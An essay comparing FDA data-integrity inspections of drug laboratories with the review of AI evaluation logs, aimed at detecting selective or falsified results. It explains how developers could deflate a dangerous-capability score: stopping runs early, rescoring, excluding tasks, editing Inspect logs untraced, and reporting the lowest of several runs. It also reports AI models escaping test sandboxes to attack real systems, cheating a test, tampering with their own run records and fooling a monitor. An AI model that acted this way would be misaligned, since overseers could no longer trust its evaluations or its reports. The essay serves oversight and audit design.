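An investigator can partly check whether a file labelled "standard" came from a standard. In an impurity test, a pure standard should not show the breakdown products found in an old tablet. An assay is harder to check because a sample containing 100 percent of the labelled drug can give almost the same main peak as the standard. The investigator then has to rely on the preparation record and on whether the peak area fits the recorded weight.

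### What the FDA may see

The inspection statute covers everything in a drug plant that bears on whether its products are adulterated, including records, files and papers. The firm must let investigators review and copy electronic data. In its guidance, the FDA gives the example of an email authorising a batch's release. The FDA says it also routinely reviews papers kept for other purposes, such as shipping records, to reconstruct what happened.

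Some firms obstruct investigators. McDowall's 2025 article mentions a warning letter about a quality control manager who told employees to stand shoulder to shoulder to keep an investigator out of part of a laboratory. A warning letter quoted by The FDA Group, a consultancy, describes another case, in which an analyst had taken home the only computer that held a firm's electronic manufacturing data. When the firm produced the computer, someone had apparently deleted the recent files.

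FDA guidance from 2014, updated in June 2024, explains what counts as obstruction under the 2012 law. Obstruction is also a reason to withhold approval of a new drug. Sklamberg says the agency will consider an import alert if a denial of access interferes with an inspection.

The FDA has less power abroad. Sidley's *US FDA Plans to Increase the Number of Surprise Foreign Inspections* (2025) notes that the inspection statute does not apply outside the United States, so the agency usually coordinates its visits with local authorities. It cannot force entry to a foreign plant, but it can keep the plant's drugs out of the American market. That threat matters less if patients depend on the drug. Baker complains that import bans exempt products that might otherwise run short.

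### How much an inspector can read in a week

Brennan reported in 2015 that inspections usually last three to seven days. A laboratory with ten HPLC instruments, each making 40 injections a day, 250 days a year, would make 100,000 injections a year. Two investigators who each spent two minutes per injection, eight hours a day for five days, would review 2,400 of them, or 2.4 percent.

Whether that is enough depends on how common hidden tests are. If a share $f$ of reported results conceal an unreported failure, and investigators check $n$ results at random, the chance that they find at least one such failure is $1-(1-f)^n$.

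| Share of results hiding a failure | 10 checked | 50 checked | 150 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 95% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 10% | 26% |

A short inspection is therefore likely to expose a laboratory that routinely hides failures, as Able did, but will probably miss an analyst who hides a few a year. The real chances of detection are lower than those in the table, which were calculated as if every concealed failure left a trace and the investigators recognised it.

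Investigators are more likely to find problems if they target their checks. Sorting a CDS by acquisition time, or listing the files that no report refers to, takes minutes and covers the whole database. PIC/S recommends that a firm's own audit trail reviews be partly random and partly targeted. That mix is sensible for inspectors too, because random checks are harder for analysts to anticipate and avoid.

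### What the records cannot reveal

Some tests leave investigators little to review. PIC/S accepts that very simple instruments may have no audit trail, and allows paper records and second-person checks instead. Swapping vials, one of the methods used at Able, may also leave no trace in a CDS. Retesting the drug could expose a swap, but the FDA tells inspectors in its programme not to collect samples during a pre-approval inspection unless their assignment calls for it or they have a specific cause.

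Baker told the senators that he and his colleagues had found laboratories that certified hundreds of results a day for products nobody had tested. Tracing a result back to its raw data should expose this when no data file exists. A laboratory could instead copy a file from an earlier batch, and the programme lists such copying among its warning signs. Real chromatograms differ slightly in their noise and peak areas even when the samples are nearly the same, so two identical chromatograms under different batch numbers are strong evidence of copying.

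Other methods exploit the rules. The FDA lets a laboratory invalidate a whole run if the suitability check fails, and McDowall warns that analysts can use this to get rid of a bad result. Suppose six injections of the standard give identical peak areas, and the analyst then sees that a sample has failed. Redrawing the baseline so that one standard peak's area grows by 6 percent raises the relative standard deviation of the six areas from zero to about 2.4 percent. If the limit is 2 percent, the run is now invalid and the analyst can start again.

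A reviewer who looked only at the samples' integration would find nothing wrong. The clues are that the analyst integrated one standard differently from the others and, according to the audit trail, made that change after the sample result appeared. McDowall cites a figure that 25 percent of FDA data integrity citations between 2005 and 2017 involved integration. He also suggests that whenever a laboratory blames a fault for a restarted run, the reviewer check the instrument log to see how staff recorded and resolved the fault.

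Interviews are less reliable at plants where staff do not speak English, because the firm supplies the translator. According to Baker, the translator is typically from the sales department, and in his experience the answers were often incomplete and slanted towards what the investigator wanted to hear. He asked the committee for independent translators.

### How often the method works

Nobody knows what share of hidden testing the FDA finds, because the cases it misses do not appear in any count. Yearly citation totals would not settle this, because a rise could mean more misconduct, more inspections or investigators who had learned where to look.

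The known fraud cases show where the information came from, though they do not give a rate either. Insiders told the FDA about Able, Thakur described Ranbaxy's practices, and Fresenius disclosed the equipment removed from Kalyani. According to published accounts, investigators found the evidence at Karkhadi, Toansa, Sri Krishna and Ava through their own searches. Insiders helped most when staff had removed evidence or inspectors had looked at the wrong records, while computer searches worked well when files or traces of them remained.

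In 2016 the FDA gave its most serious classification to 14 percent of inspections in India and 21 percent in China, compared with 5 percent in both the United States and the European Union, according to Sklamberg's slides. These differences are hard to interpret because the figures cover all kinds of deficiencies and the agency chooses many plants according to risk. Sklamberg also mentions a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that called for more oversight of foreign drug manufacturing.

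These numbers are consistent with a much less pessimistic view than Baker's. He says he has no doubt that substandard generics from countries without recognised regulators cause deaths in the United States every day, but he gave the committee no data to support this. His direct observations are more persuasive. At announced visits he smelled fresh paint and found empty bins, and he says some employees had been sent home. He also describes plants that failed an inspection, staged a good one a year or two later and then returned to their old practices. He now runs a quality assurance consultancy, so he has some commercial interest in stricter oversight, but he has seen far more of these plants than most people who write about them.

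Baker wants an independent laboratory to test every batch from such countries. This would bypass false records and would probably catch a batch with too little active ingredient. It would be less likely to catch contamination or weak tablets scattered through a batch, because the laboratory could test only a small sample.

### The burden of reviewing audit trails

Audit trails can be very long, and most entries are routine. In comments on a draft of the PIC/S guide, the industry body ISPE (2019) argued that firms should use risk management to decide when and where they need audit trail entries. It accepted that someone should review any trail that exists.

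Regulators have largely met this complaint by limiting what firms must review rather than what they must record. The final PIC/S guide allows review by exception, in which the reviewer looks only at anomalous or unauthorised activity. If permission settings prevent users from changing the data, the firm may not need to examine the related trail in detail. The FDA lets firms review records of instrument status, communications and alerts at intervals based on risk.

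This is a reasonable compromise, and better than recording less, because a reviewer can return to an entry that looked unimportant only if the system recorded it. But exceptions are hard to define. A filter that selects edits and deletions would miss a trial injection that an analyst ran under the name "demo" and never changed or deleted. PIC/S avoids this by also asking firms to check whether anyone generated relevant data and did not report it.

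A firm can also have a review procedure and not follow it. Redica quotes a warning letter to a firm that introduced a procedure for reviewing its HPLC system's audit trails on 11 January 2016 but had not done any reviews by the time the FDA inspected it.

### Surprise visits, new European rules and AI

On 6 May 2025 the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced inspections of foreign plants. American plants already got little or no notice of most inspections, while foreign ones had got up to 12 weeks' notice, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). The agency also planned to clarify that investigators should refuse transport and lodging from the firms they inspect. Baker's team had sometimes booked its travel on Expedia instead of the embassy's system, in case someone warned the plants.

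The FDA argued that it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad even though foreign firms had time to prepare. The 2016 figures suggest that advance notice is only part of the explanation, since plants in the European Union were also foreign and did as well as American ones. Comparing announced and unannounced visits to similar plants would provide better evidence. The FDA began a pilot in India in March 2022 and in China in July 2023. By May 2024, it had made 94 of 114 inspections in India and 16 of 28 in China unannounced, according to NSF's *US FDA Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections Outside of the USA* (2025), but the totals do not include the inspectors' findings.

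Surprise visits are also harder to arrange. RAPS's *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections* says the agency had reportedly paused the pilot after laying off thousands of staff on 1 April 2025, including many who organised travel. Even Baker thinks it would be impractical to make every foreign inspection unannounced. For some pre-approval inspections, the FDA needs to see the new product being made, so it has to give the plant time to schedule production.

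The agency's commissioner, Martin Makary, also wanted shorter visits. The FDA Group's *Unannounced FDA Foreign Inspections Expand as Administration Pushes Domestic Manufacturing* quotes him as saying that inspectors would no longer stay for three to four weeks, so that the FDA could do more inspections with the same resources. More inspections would help it find plants with obvious problems. But the investigators at Able needed 29 days, and a team that has to leave after three days may not have time to recover deleted files or follow up on what an analyst tells them.

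In July 2025 the European Union published drafts of a new Annex 11, its rules on computer systems in drug manufacturing, and of a new chapter on documentation. The existing versions date from 2011. McDowall describes the drafts as greatly expanded and harder to implement, and blames this on firms that kept falsifying data despite two decades of guidance.

The FDA has also begun to use AI to look for leads. A guest column in Cell & Gene (2026) describes a tool that queries company and agency databases to find unnoticed connections. According to the column, the tool is faster and more thorough than keyword searches and pivot tables. It could greatly reduce the sampling problem if inspectors could run it on a complete copy of a CDS, for example to list every injection with no reported result. It could not find a test that staff had run on an instrument they removed before the visit.

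## What the logs of AI evaluation runs record, and how results can be selected

An AI evaluation run usually leaves a fuller record than an HPLC run, because its log can contain everything the model read and wrote, while a chromatography system cannot record what is in a vial. But the people who run the evaluation can often delete or rewrite the log, and the log of one run contains nothing about unreported runs.

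The details below come from Inspect, an open-source testing framework made by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. Developers also use other software, which may record more or less.

### One run, from the prompt to the score

Suppose a developer tests whether a new model could break into computers. The test has 50 capture-the-flag tasks, each requiring the model to find a secret piece of text (the flag) on another machine. The developer has promised stronger safeguards if the model solves 20 percent or more, so a low score is convenient for the developer, unlike in most AI tests.

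The developer chooses a model version, writes a prompt with the instructions, and gives the model tools, such as a command line, inside a sandbox (an isolated computer environment). Sampling settings control the randomness in the model's choice of words, and this randomness can lead the same model to solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. A token limit caps how much text the model can process on each task. If the developer repeats the tasks, each pass through them is an epoch in Inspect's terminology.

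On each task the model runs a command, reads the output and repeats this until it gives an answer or reaches a limit. A scorer then marks the answer. In this test the scorer can be a short program that compares the answer with the flag, but for open-ended answers it is often another model, called a grader. If the developer doesn't name a grader, Inspect's built-in one uses the model under test to grade its own answers, according to UK AISI.

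If the model solves 11 of the 50 tasks, it scores 22 percent. The arithmetic is simpler than in a drug assay, but someone has to decide which attempts count. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four tasks: a right answer, a wrong answer, an error during scoring, and a grader's reply that the scorer could not read. Inspect leaves out the last two and reports 50 percent accuracy. If the error had happened while the model was working, the developer could have chosen to score the unfinished attempt, and counting it as wrong would have lowered the accuracy to 33 percent.

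If the model refuses a task, the attempt normally counts as a failure, so a model that is able to break into a computer but refuses can look less capable than it is.

### What the log contains

UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists the contents of a log file, which include the model's name, sampling settings, limits, task identifiers, and software package versions. The log also identifies the commit (saved version) of the test's code and notes whether the code had uncommitted changes. A reviewer can therefore tell whether someone had changed the code since that commit, but not what they changed.

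For each task, the log contains the conversation, the model's actions, the score, the start and end times, any errors, and any limit that stopped the attempt. If someone changes a setting during a run, Inspect records the new value, who changed it and when.

The software versions matter because a bug can change a score even when the test stays the same. Until a fix in October 2026, two of Inspect's scorers could give full marks if the reference answer was effectively blank, according to UK AISI's *Changelog*.

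Two logs with the same model name may describe tests of different models, even if the developer did nothing wrong. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that some providers replaced a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without changing the name or telling users. Services that resell access to many models could also supply differently compressed versions under one name.

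### Failed, cancelled and crashed runs

Inspect writes a log even if a run fails or a user interrupts it, and marks the log's status as "error" or "cancelled". If the program crashes, the status remains "started" and some finished tasks may be missing from the file. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, a separate database keeps those tasks for three days so the user can recover them.

When a user retries a failed run, Inspect reuses the completed tasks and creates a new log with the same task identifier, so a reviewer who has both logs can connect them. If the user instead abandons the first run and starts a new one, the logs don't have that link.

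Inspect can display scores during a run, so a user could stop the run because of its results, as Kalyani's analysts did. Inspect can then score the tasks completed so far. If a user stopped a 50-task run after 30 tasks and the model had solved 4 of them, its score would be 13 percent. The log would contain both the planned and completed number of tasks, so a reviewer who opened it could see that 20 were missing, but a reader couldn't tell this from the published percentage alone.

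According to UK AISI's *Eval Sets*, when a user runs a group of tests together, Inspect automatically retries up to ten times and deletes the logs of failed attempts once a test succeeds, unless the user turns deletion off. Since version 0.3.277, released on 6 October 2026, it also deletes older interrupted logs that its own attempts left behind. The reason is innocent, since the final log reuses the completed tasks and the old files are mostly duplicates, but the deletion can also remove evidence of how often the test failed. The FDA wants drug laboratories to keep even aborted injections.

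Retries can also bias a score. UK AISI warns that if only some kinds of task trigger errors, those tasks will be "re-rolled" more often than the rest, giving the model extra attempts at them. In a test for dangerous capabilities, retries could instead lower the score if the sandbox tended to crash just as the model was succeeding, because each retry would give the model another chance to fail. Inspect records the errors behind these retries, and UK AISI recommends checking whether the retried tasks have significantly different results.

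### Rescoring and editing

A user can apply a new scorer to a finished log without rerunning the model, much as a chemist can reprocess a chromatogram. By default, Inspect saves a new file and keeps the old scores beside the new ones, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*. The user can also overwrite the old scores.

UK AISI's *Log Files* describes how to correct the score of a single task. Inspect's editing function keeps the original value and records who made the change and when, but giving a reason is optional. UK AISI's *inspect log* describes commands for excluding tasks from a finished run. If a developer excluded two solved tasks from the danger test, the result would fall from 11 out of 50 (22 percent) to 9 out of 48 (18.75 percent), which is under the limit. The exclusion may be justified, for example if the flag was visible in the instructions. Inspect rewrites the file but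 keeps the earlier scores in the file's history, so a reviewer could look at the two tasks and judge whether excluding them was justified.

UK AISI describes this history as an audit trail, but it gives much less protection than the kind the FDA expects. Part 11 requires the system to record changes independently of the person making them. Inspect records a change only if the user makes it through Inspect's editing functions, and the user can type in the name of the change's author. UK AISI's instructions also show how to load a log in Python, change its contents and save it to the same place. Someone who altered a score this way would not necessarily leave an entry in the history.

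This design is reasonable for a research tool because researchers often need to correct and reanalyse their own data. But a clean edit history is not good evidence that nobody changed the scores unless someone else holds an earlier copy of the file.

### Where selection leaves a trace

The table assumes that the reviewer has the original log of the reported run and that nobody has tampered with it.

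| How someone could select a result | Trace in that log | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Leave other runs unreported | None | The other logs, or another record that the runs took place |
| Stop the run early | Status, and the planned and completed numbers of tasks | The reason for stopping |
| Change the scorer | The new scorer, and the old scores unless the user overwrote them | The results of other scorers the developer tried |
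| Drop tasks | The tasks that ran, and any later exclusions | The full list of tasks in the original test |
| Test a different model version | The model's name | Proof of which weights the provider used |
| Use a weak prompt, few tools or a low token limit | The prompt, tools and limit | The score the model would get with better ones |
| Choose how to combine repeats | The rule and the individual scores | Whether the developer chose the rule in advance |

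How repeats are combined can matter more than any of the other choices. If a model has a 22 percent chance of solving each task on each attempt and gets five attempts per task, its average score is about 22 percent. The expected score is 71 percent if a task counts as solved when at least one attempt succeeds, and 0.05 percent if all five must succeed. Inspect offers all of these rules. Counting any success is probably best for a danger test when an attacker could try again after a failure, while requiring five successes makes more sense for a product that has to be reliable.

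Weak prompting is the hardest problem to judge from a log. A reviewer can read the prompt but cannot tell how well the model would have done with a different one. Kapoor and colleagues found an example in AssistantBench, a test of web research whose prompt told models not to guess. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, then gave no answer even when they had found the right information, because they were uncertain that it was sufficient. The instruction unintentionally lowered their scores.

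In most of the comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues, setting a model to reason for longer reduced its accuracy. So a reviewer cannot assume that a developer who chose a lower setting was trying to hide what the model could do. The best check is to rerun the test with other prompts and settings.

### The lowest of five runs

Suppose the model's true success rate in the danger test is 22 percent, which is over the limit of 20 percent. Because 10 out of 50 is exactly 20 percent, the model must solve 9 tasks or fewer to score below the limit. If the attempts are independent and the model has the same chance on each task, the probability of this in one run is

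$$\sum_{k=0}^{9}\binom{50}{k}\,0.22^{k}\,0.78^{50-k} = 0.313$$

The formula used for Barr's retests also gives the chance that at least one of several runs falls below the limit. With five runs, that chance is $1-(1-0.313)^5$, or 84.7 percent. The table compares reporting only the lowest score with pooling all the runs into one result.

| Number of runs | Chance that the lowest score is below 20% | Chance that the pooled score is below 20% |
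|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 53% | 28% |
| 3 | 68% | 25% |
| 5 | 85% | 20% |
| 10 | 98% | 13% |

Pooling helps more slowly here than in the tablet example because the true rate is so close to the limit. Even with 500 attempts in total, the model would score below the limit about one time in eight.

In practice, developers often repeat the same 50 tasks, and some tasks are much harder than others. If the model solves each of ten tasks 95 percent of the time and each of the other forty 3.75 percent of the time, its average is still 22 percent, but its score varies less from run to run. A single run falls below the limit about 12 percent of the time, and the lowest of five runs does so about 47 percent of the time. If the model always got the same result on each task, every run would give the same score, and a developer would gain nothing by picking the lowest.

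Repeating the tasks does not correct for a poor choice of tasks, though. If these 50 are unusually hard for this model, all five scores and their average will tend to be too low.

A single score of 9 out of 50 is weak evidence in any case that the true success rate is below 20 percent. Inspect can calculate a Wilson interval, which is a range of true success rates reasonably consistent with a set of pass-or-fail results. Here the 95 percent interval runs from about 10 to 31 percent.

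The developer could require the whole interval to be below 20 percent, which would take 4 successes or fewer. A model with a true rate of 22 percent would then pass only 0.8 percent of the time in one run, and about 4 percent of the time if the developer reported the lowest result of five runs. But a much safer model, with a true rate of 10 percent, would fail more than half the time. Adding tasks to the test would reduce that problem.

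### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The clearest evidence of unreported results comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking where developers want a high score. Users of the site compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the site had an unstated policy of letting a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private variants in one month before it released Llama 4.

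If all 27 variants had been equally good, the best score would still have been about two standard errors above the true value on average, by chance. The variants probably differed in quality, so part of the winner's lead may have been real. This differs somewhat from retesting a single batch, because a company may have good reason to try several designs and release the one people prefer. But the winning score is still likely to be too high, and readers can't correct for this without knowing how many variants the company tried.

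Chatbot Arena allowed private testing, so the findings show selective reporting but do not show that Meta or any other company broke the site's rules. Singh and colleagues also noted that the model version on the leaderboard did not have to match the one available to customers.

The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that users were seeing one of Cohere's models less often than competing models. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores raises the expected result whoever does it, so their conclusion about selection does not depend on their motives. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing can be useful, but want the site to publish every score permanently and limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time.

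### Faults that only the transcripts reveal

A developer can report every run and still publish a misleading score. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on tasks from nine benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts at a cost of about $40,000. They then searched the transcripts of four benchmarks with an AI tool and found that some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets. A scorer that checks only the final answer would mark this as correct. In a flight-booking test, agents used the wrong credit card.

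The search also exposed a mistake in the researchers' own work. One of the programs that connected the models to their tools had leaked test data to the models. The researchers excluded that program's results from their analysis and explained why, even though they had already spent a significant amount on those runs.

These faults can make a model seem more or less dangerous than it is. A model that looks up answers will seem more dangerous, but Kapoor and colleagues also warn that the connecting software can fail silently, which makes a model look less capable. A developer who welcomes a low score has little incentive to look for that kind of failure. Analysts at Kalyani showed the same imbalance when they looked for laboratory errors only after a bad result.

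Software can help reviewers read transcripts. UK AISI's *Analysis* recommends scanning them for refusals, misconfigured test environments and signs that the model has detected the evaluation.

### Anthropic's search of its old runs

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched the logs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

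The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests. A reviewer who read only the prompts would have believed that the environment was sealed, but the transcripts contained the models' actions on real websites. The affected runs were also so rare that a random check of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six. Anthropic acknowledged that it and its partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

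Anthropic wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, that its first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering files for METR, an independent organisation that was going to investigate. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, with no others of similar or worse severity. This is fairly reassuring, but how reassuring depends on how well the two scans worked. The failures, which Anthropic disclosed itself, are evidence of error and inadequate review, but they do not suggest that the company had selected favourable test results.

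The company also changed its interpretation of the transcripts. In July it wrote that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on the models' own explanations.

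The same explanations can mislead an automated reviewer. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public site. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

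## Which inspection habits carry over to AI evaluation logs

Most of an FDA investigator's habits would carry over to AI evaluation logs. Some would be easier to apply there, because software can search millions of transcripts and recalculate a score in seconds. The main difficulties are that no law requires AI developers to keep a complete list of their runs, and that testing a model well involves far more legitimate repetition than testing a tablet well. The examples below continue the hypothetical danger test, in which a developer promises stronger safeguards if its model solves 20 percent of 50 hacking tasks, then reports that it solved 9, or 18 percent.

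### Demanding every run behind a reported number

A reviewer would start with the 18 percent score, open the log and recalculate it from the transcripts. The reviewer would then ask for every other run of the same tasks on the same model. Each run should either be part of the published result or have a documented reason for being left out.

The recalculation works better than in a drug laboratory, because the log contains what the model did. The request for other runs is harder to define. A drug investigator can use a batch number to tell which injections belong together, but a developer saves many versions of a model during training and may try the tasks on several of them. Engineers also run a few tasks to check that the tools work. "All runs" could therefore mean thousands of files or, on a narrow reading, one. A workable request would cover every run of any of the 50 tasks on the released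 version and on versions from the weeks before it, whatever the prompt.

Even a company searching in good faith can miss some of its own runs, as Anthropic did when it relied on an AI agent to find the transcripts of its cybersecurity tests.

Outside reviewers often see much less than the logs. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the company's argument using only its internal report. They disclosed this and called the review relatively lightweight. Reviewers who see only a report can find weak reasoning in it, but they cannot find a run that it leaves out. The FDA's inspectors had a similar problem at Able when they read only printouts.

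The habit should carry over almost unchanged, as long as the reviewer has some way to tell whether the list of runs is complete.

### Checking the logs against compute records

A drug investigator compares the chromatography files with the instrument logbook. For AI runs, the equivalent of the logbook is a record of the computing they used. A job scheduler, the program that assigns work to a company's processors, records when each job started and ended. A company that sells access to a model counts the tokens (short pieces of text) that each customer's account uses.

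Suppose the developer hands over two logs, and the reviewer compares them with the scheduler and the token bill:

| Job | Started | Duration | Tokens | Log supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4101 | Monday 9:00 | 3 h 5 min | 20.3 million | None |
| 4107 | Monday 14:00 | 2 h 55 min | 19.8 million | None |
| 4112 | Tuesday 9:30 | 10 min | 0.9 million | Yes, ended in an error |
| 4118 | Tuesday 10:00 | 3 h | 20.1 million | Yes, 9 of 50 solved |

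About two-thirds of the tokens belong to jobs without a log. Jobs 4101 and 4107 are about as long as the reported run, so they were probably full runs of the same test. As with the activity log at Ava, the reviewer can tell that something ran but not the result. The developer may have an innocent explanation, such as a different test of similar length, and could support it by producing the files.

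This check is most reliable when an outside company keeps the billing records, because the tester cannot edit them. It is weaker when a developer runs its own data centres and controls both the scheduler and the logs. An employee could also run the test from a general research account. If a company used a trillion tokens a day, a 20-million-token run would be 0.002 percent of the day's total, and nobody would find it by looking at the bill. Requiring staff to run all safety tests from a dedicated account would help, but it would not stop someone determined to avoid it.

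Reconciliation is still the habit most worth adopting. Every other check starts from the logs the developer supplied, so only reconciliation can reveal that other logs existed.

### Looking for gaps, reused names and copies

Looking for gaps in numbering is less useful with AI logs. Inspect's default file names contain the time, the task and a random identifier, so a deleted log leaves no missing number. A developer could fix this by numbering its runs in order, as Able was supposed to number its notebooks. Scheduler job numbers may already provide such a sequence, but they usually cover all of a company's work, so most gaps between two evaluation jobs are harmless.

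Near-duplicate runs are also weaker evidence in AI evaluation logs than in a drug laboratory. At Sri Krishna, two file names that differed by one space led to a hidden set of samples. An AI developer may have dozens of runs that differ by one sentence in the prompt, for good reasons. A program can list them quickly, but somebody then has to find out why the developer reported one and not the others.

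Copied results are much easier to detect. Suppose two separate attempts at a task have a 90 percent chance of choosing the same word at each step. The chance that they match for 1,000 words is $0.9^{1000}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-46}$. If two long transcripts from supposedly separate runs are identical, then someone copied one, the software reused a stored reply, or the developer turned down the randomness. The logged settings should help distinguish these explanations.

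### Requiring a reason for every aborted run

The FDA's rule from Kalyani also applies to AI runs, so a disappointing score is not evidence of a fault. A developer who stops a run should name a fault that someone could confirm without knowing the score, such as a crashed sandbox.

Real faults do occur. UK AISI describes a cybersecurity evaluation that its staff accidentally misconfigured, making it impossible to solve. A score of zero on that evaluation would be like an assay result obtained with the wrong standard, and the evaluators could prove the error by inspecting the environment. Software can also hide all the scores until the run is complete so that nobody can react to them during the run, a safeguard that an HPLC analyst watching a chromatogram does not have.

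The FDA's instruction to let automated runs finish should not carry over, because letting an AI run continue can be dangerous. In UK AISI's unsolvable test, the model tried to cheat by running code on an outside internet service in an attempt to reach the institute's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. Staff who see something like this should stop the run immediately, keep the partial log, record the reason for stopping and count the run in the total.

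### Fixing the number of runs in advance

Judge Wolin required drug firms to set a stopping point before they began retesting. The same rule would prevent a developer from running a test for dangerous capabilities five times and reporting the lowest score. But the rule suits only the final measurement. Before that, a developer should try many prompts, tools and settings, because an attacker would do the same and a single attempt would probably underestimate what the model can do.

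That freedom creates its own selection problem. Suppose the developer tries 20 prompts once each on the same 50 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 22 percent with every prompt. If the attempts are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will average about 33 percent and the lowest about 12 percent. The developer could publish either score without altering any file.

The usual remedy in machine learning is to use two sets of tasks. The developer experiments freely on the first set and picks the prompt with the highest score. It then runs that prompt a preset number of times on the second set, which it has not used before, and reports all the results. In this example, the final score would again average 22 percent. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer can skip the second step if it reports the highest exploratory score, since overestimating the danger is at least cautious.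 Doing the same on a product benchmark would make the product look better than it is.

Preparing fresh tasks is expensive, and a set is no longer fresh once the developer has used it to make decisions. Singh and colleagues suggest a simpler rule for Chatbot Arena, a limit of perhaps three private variants per company. That makes sense for a public ranking, where every extra variant helps the company. But on a danger test, a limit of three prompts would give a developer an excuse not to search thoroughly.

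### Reviewing rescoring as reprocessing

The FDA asks laboratories that reprocess a chromatogram to keep both versions and document the reason. AI developers could adopt this rule unchanged for rescoring. Reviewing the change is easier with AI logs, because the reviewer can apply the old scorer to the saved transcripts, list the tasks whose scores changed and read those transcripts. If another model did the grading, the log also has to contain the grader's replies and exact version, because the provider may no longer offer that model.

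Reading only the changed tasks is not enough, though. Suppose the model solved 11 of 50 tasks. The developer reads only those 11 transcripts and correctly excludes two, as in the earlier example, which brings the score below the limit. If the sandbox was also broken in three of the 39 unread failures, the developer should exclude those too. The score is then 9 out of 45, which is exactly 20 percent and triggers the safeguards.

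A reviewer should therefore ask how the developer chose which transcripts to check. An automated monitor can read all of them, which removes this kind of selection, but it also makes mistakes. UK AISI revised its monitor for cheating several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on examples that people had identified, but still treats the monitor's counts as a minimum.

### Individual logins and protection from deletion

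There is no good argument for letting testers share an account or delete the logs of their own runs. Commercial cloud storage can lock a file so that nobody can change or remove it before a set date, and each log can include the name of the person who started the run. These controls are cheap and carry over directly. They would matter more for AI evaluations than in the drug cases, because an Inspect log is easy to alter without anyone noticing.

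Unlike a drug sample, an AI agent may be able to access the files that record what it did. OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to tamper with their own run records and weaken the monitoring of internal workloads, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The agents' written reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence that they had succeeded in altering it. A developer should therefore deny both the tester and the model under test access to the logs. If agents start runs on behalf of staff, each agent needs its own account and a named person responsible for it.

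Keeping every evaluation log can be dangerous in a way that keeping every chromatogram is not, because a transcript may show a model successfully attacking a computer system or giving accurate advice on making a pathogen. This is a reason to limit who can read such logs and to store them securely, but a tester who wants to delete one should still need someone else's approval.

### Reviewing old runs after a finding

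When the FDA found hidden tests, it told firms to review years of past data. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, including those from safety tests, reinforcement learning environments (tasks used in training) and assistant agents. No drug laboratory could re-examine its history on that scale, so reviewing past records works better for AI logs than for drug tests.

But the results of even a large search depend on the reviewer's judgment. Claude judged the flagged transcripts, so a blind spot shared by several Claude models could affect both the original behaviour and the review. Having a different company's model read a random sample would be a fairly easy check.

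The FDA also told Sun and Ranbaxy to have outsiders interview current and former employees. AI companies should do the same, because no search of transcripts will find a run that an employee deleted or never logged.

### No agreed specification

The habits above depend on everyone knowing what a bad result is. A drug batch has a specification, and the laboratory tests it with a validated method, meaning one it has shown to measure what it should.

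Most AI tests have neither. In the invented example, the developer chose the 20 percent limit itself, and another developer might choose 40 percent or use different tasks. If a company has set no limit, it has no failing results to hide, only results it likes more or less. The FDA's procedure for out-of-specification results cannot begin without a limit.

A developer can partly solve this by publishing its limits and methods before testing. Reviewers could then hold it to its own rules, much as the FDA faulted Able for exceeding its own retest limit, but they still could not tell whether the limits were sensible. Drug manufacturers often write the first version of their own specifications too, but regulators review them and the USP publishes common standards, while AI testing has no equally settled system of review or standards.

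### Running the model again

A reviewer can repeat an AI test much more easily than a drug test. Drug firms keep some tablets from each batch, but testing uses them up and storage changes them. When Sun retested old samples, the passing results could not fully settle what the first failures had meant. A stored model does not age, so anyone with the weights and the test environment can run it again as often as they like.

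After Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task in UK AISI's own tests, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built simulated copies of the evaluation and put the model back in them, as described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model again frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly. A single transcript could not have shown that the behaviour was common or that it extended beyond one model.

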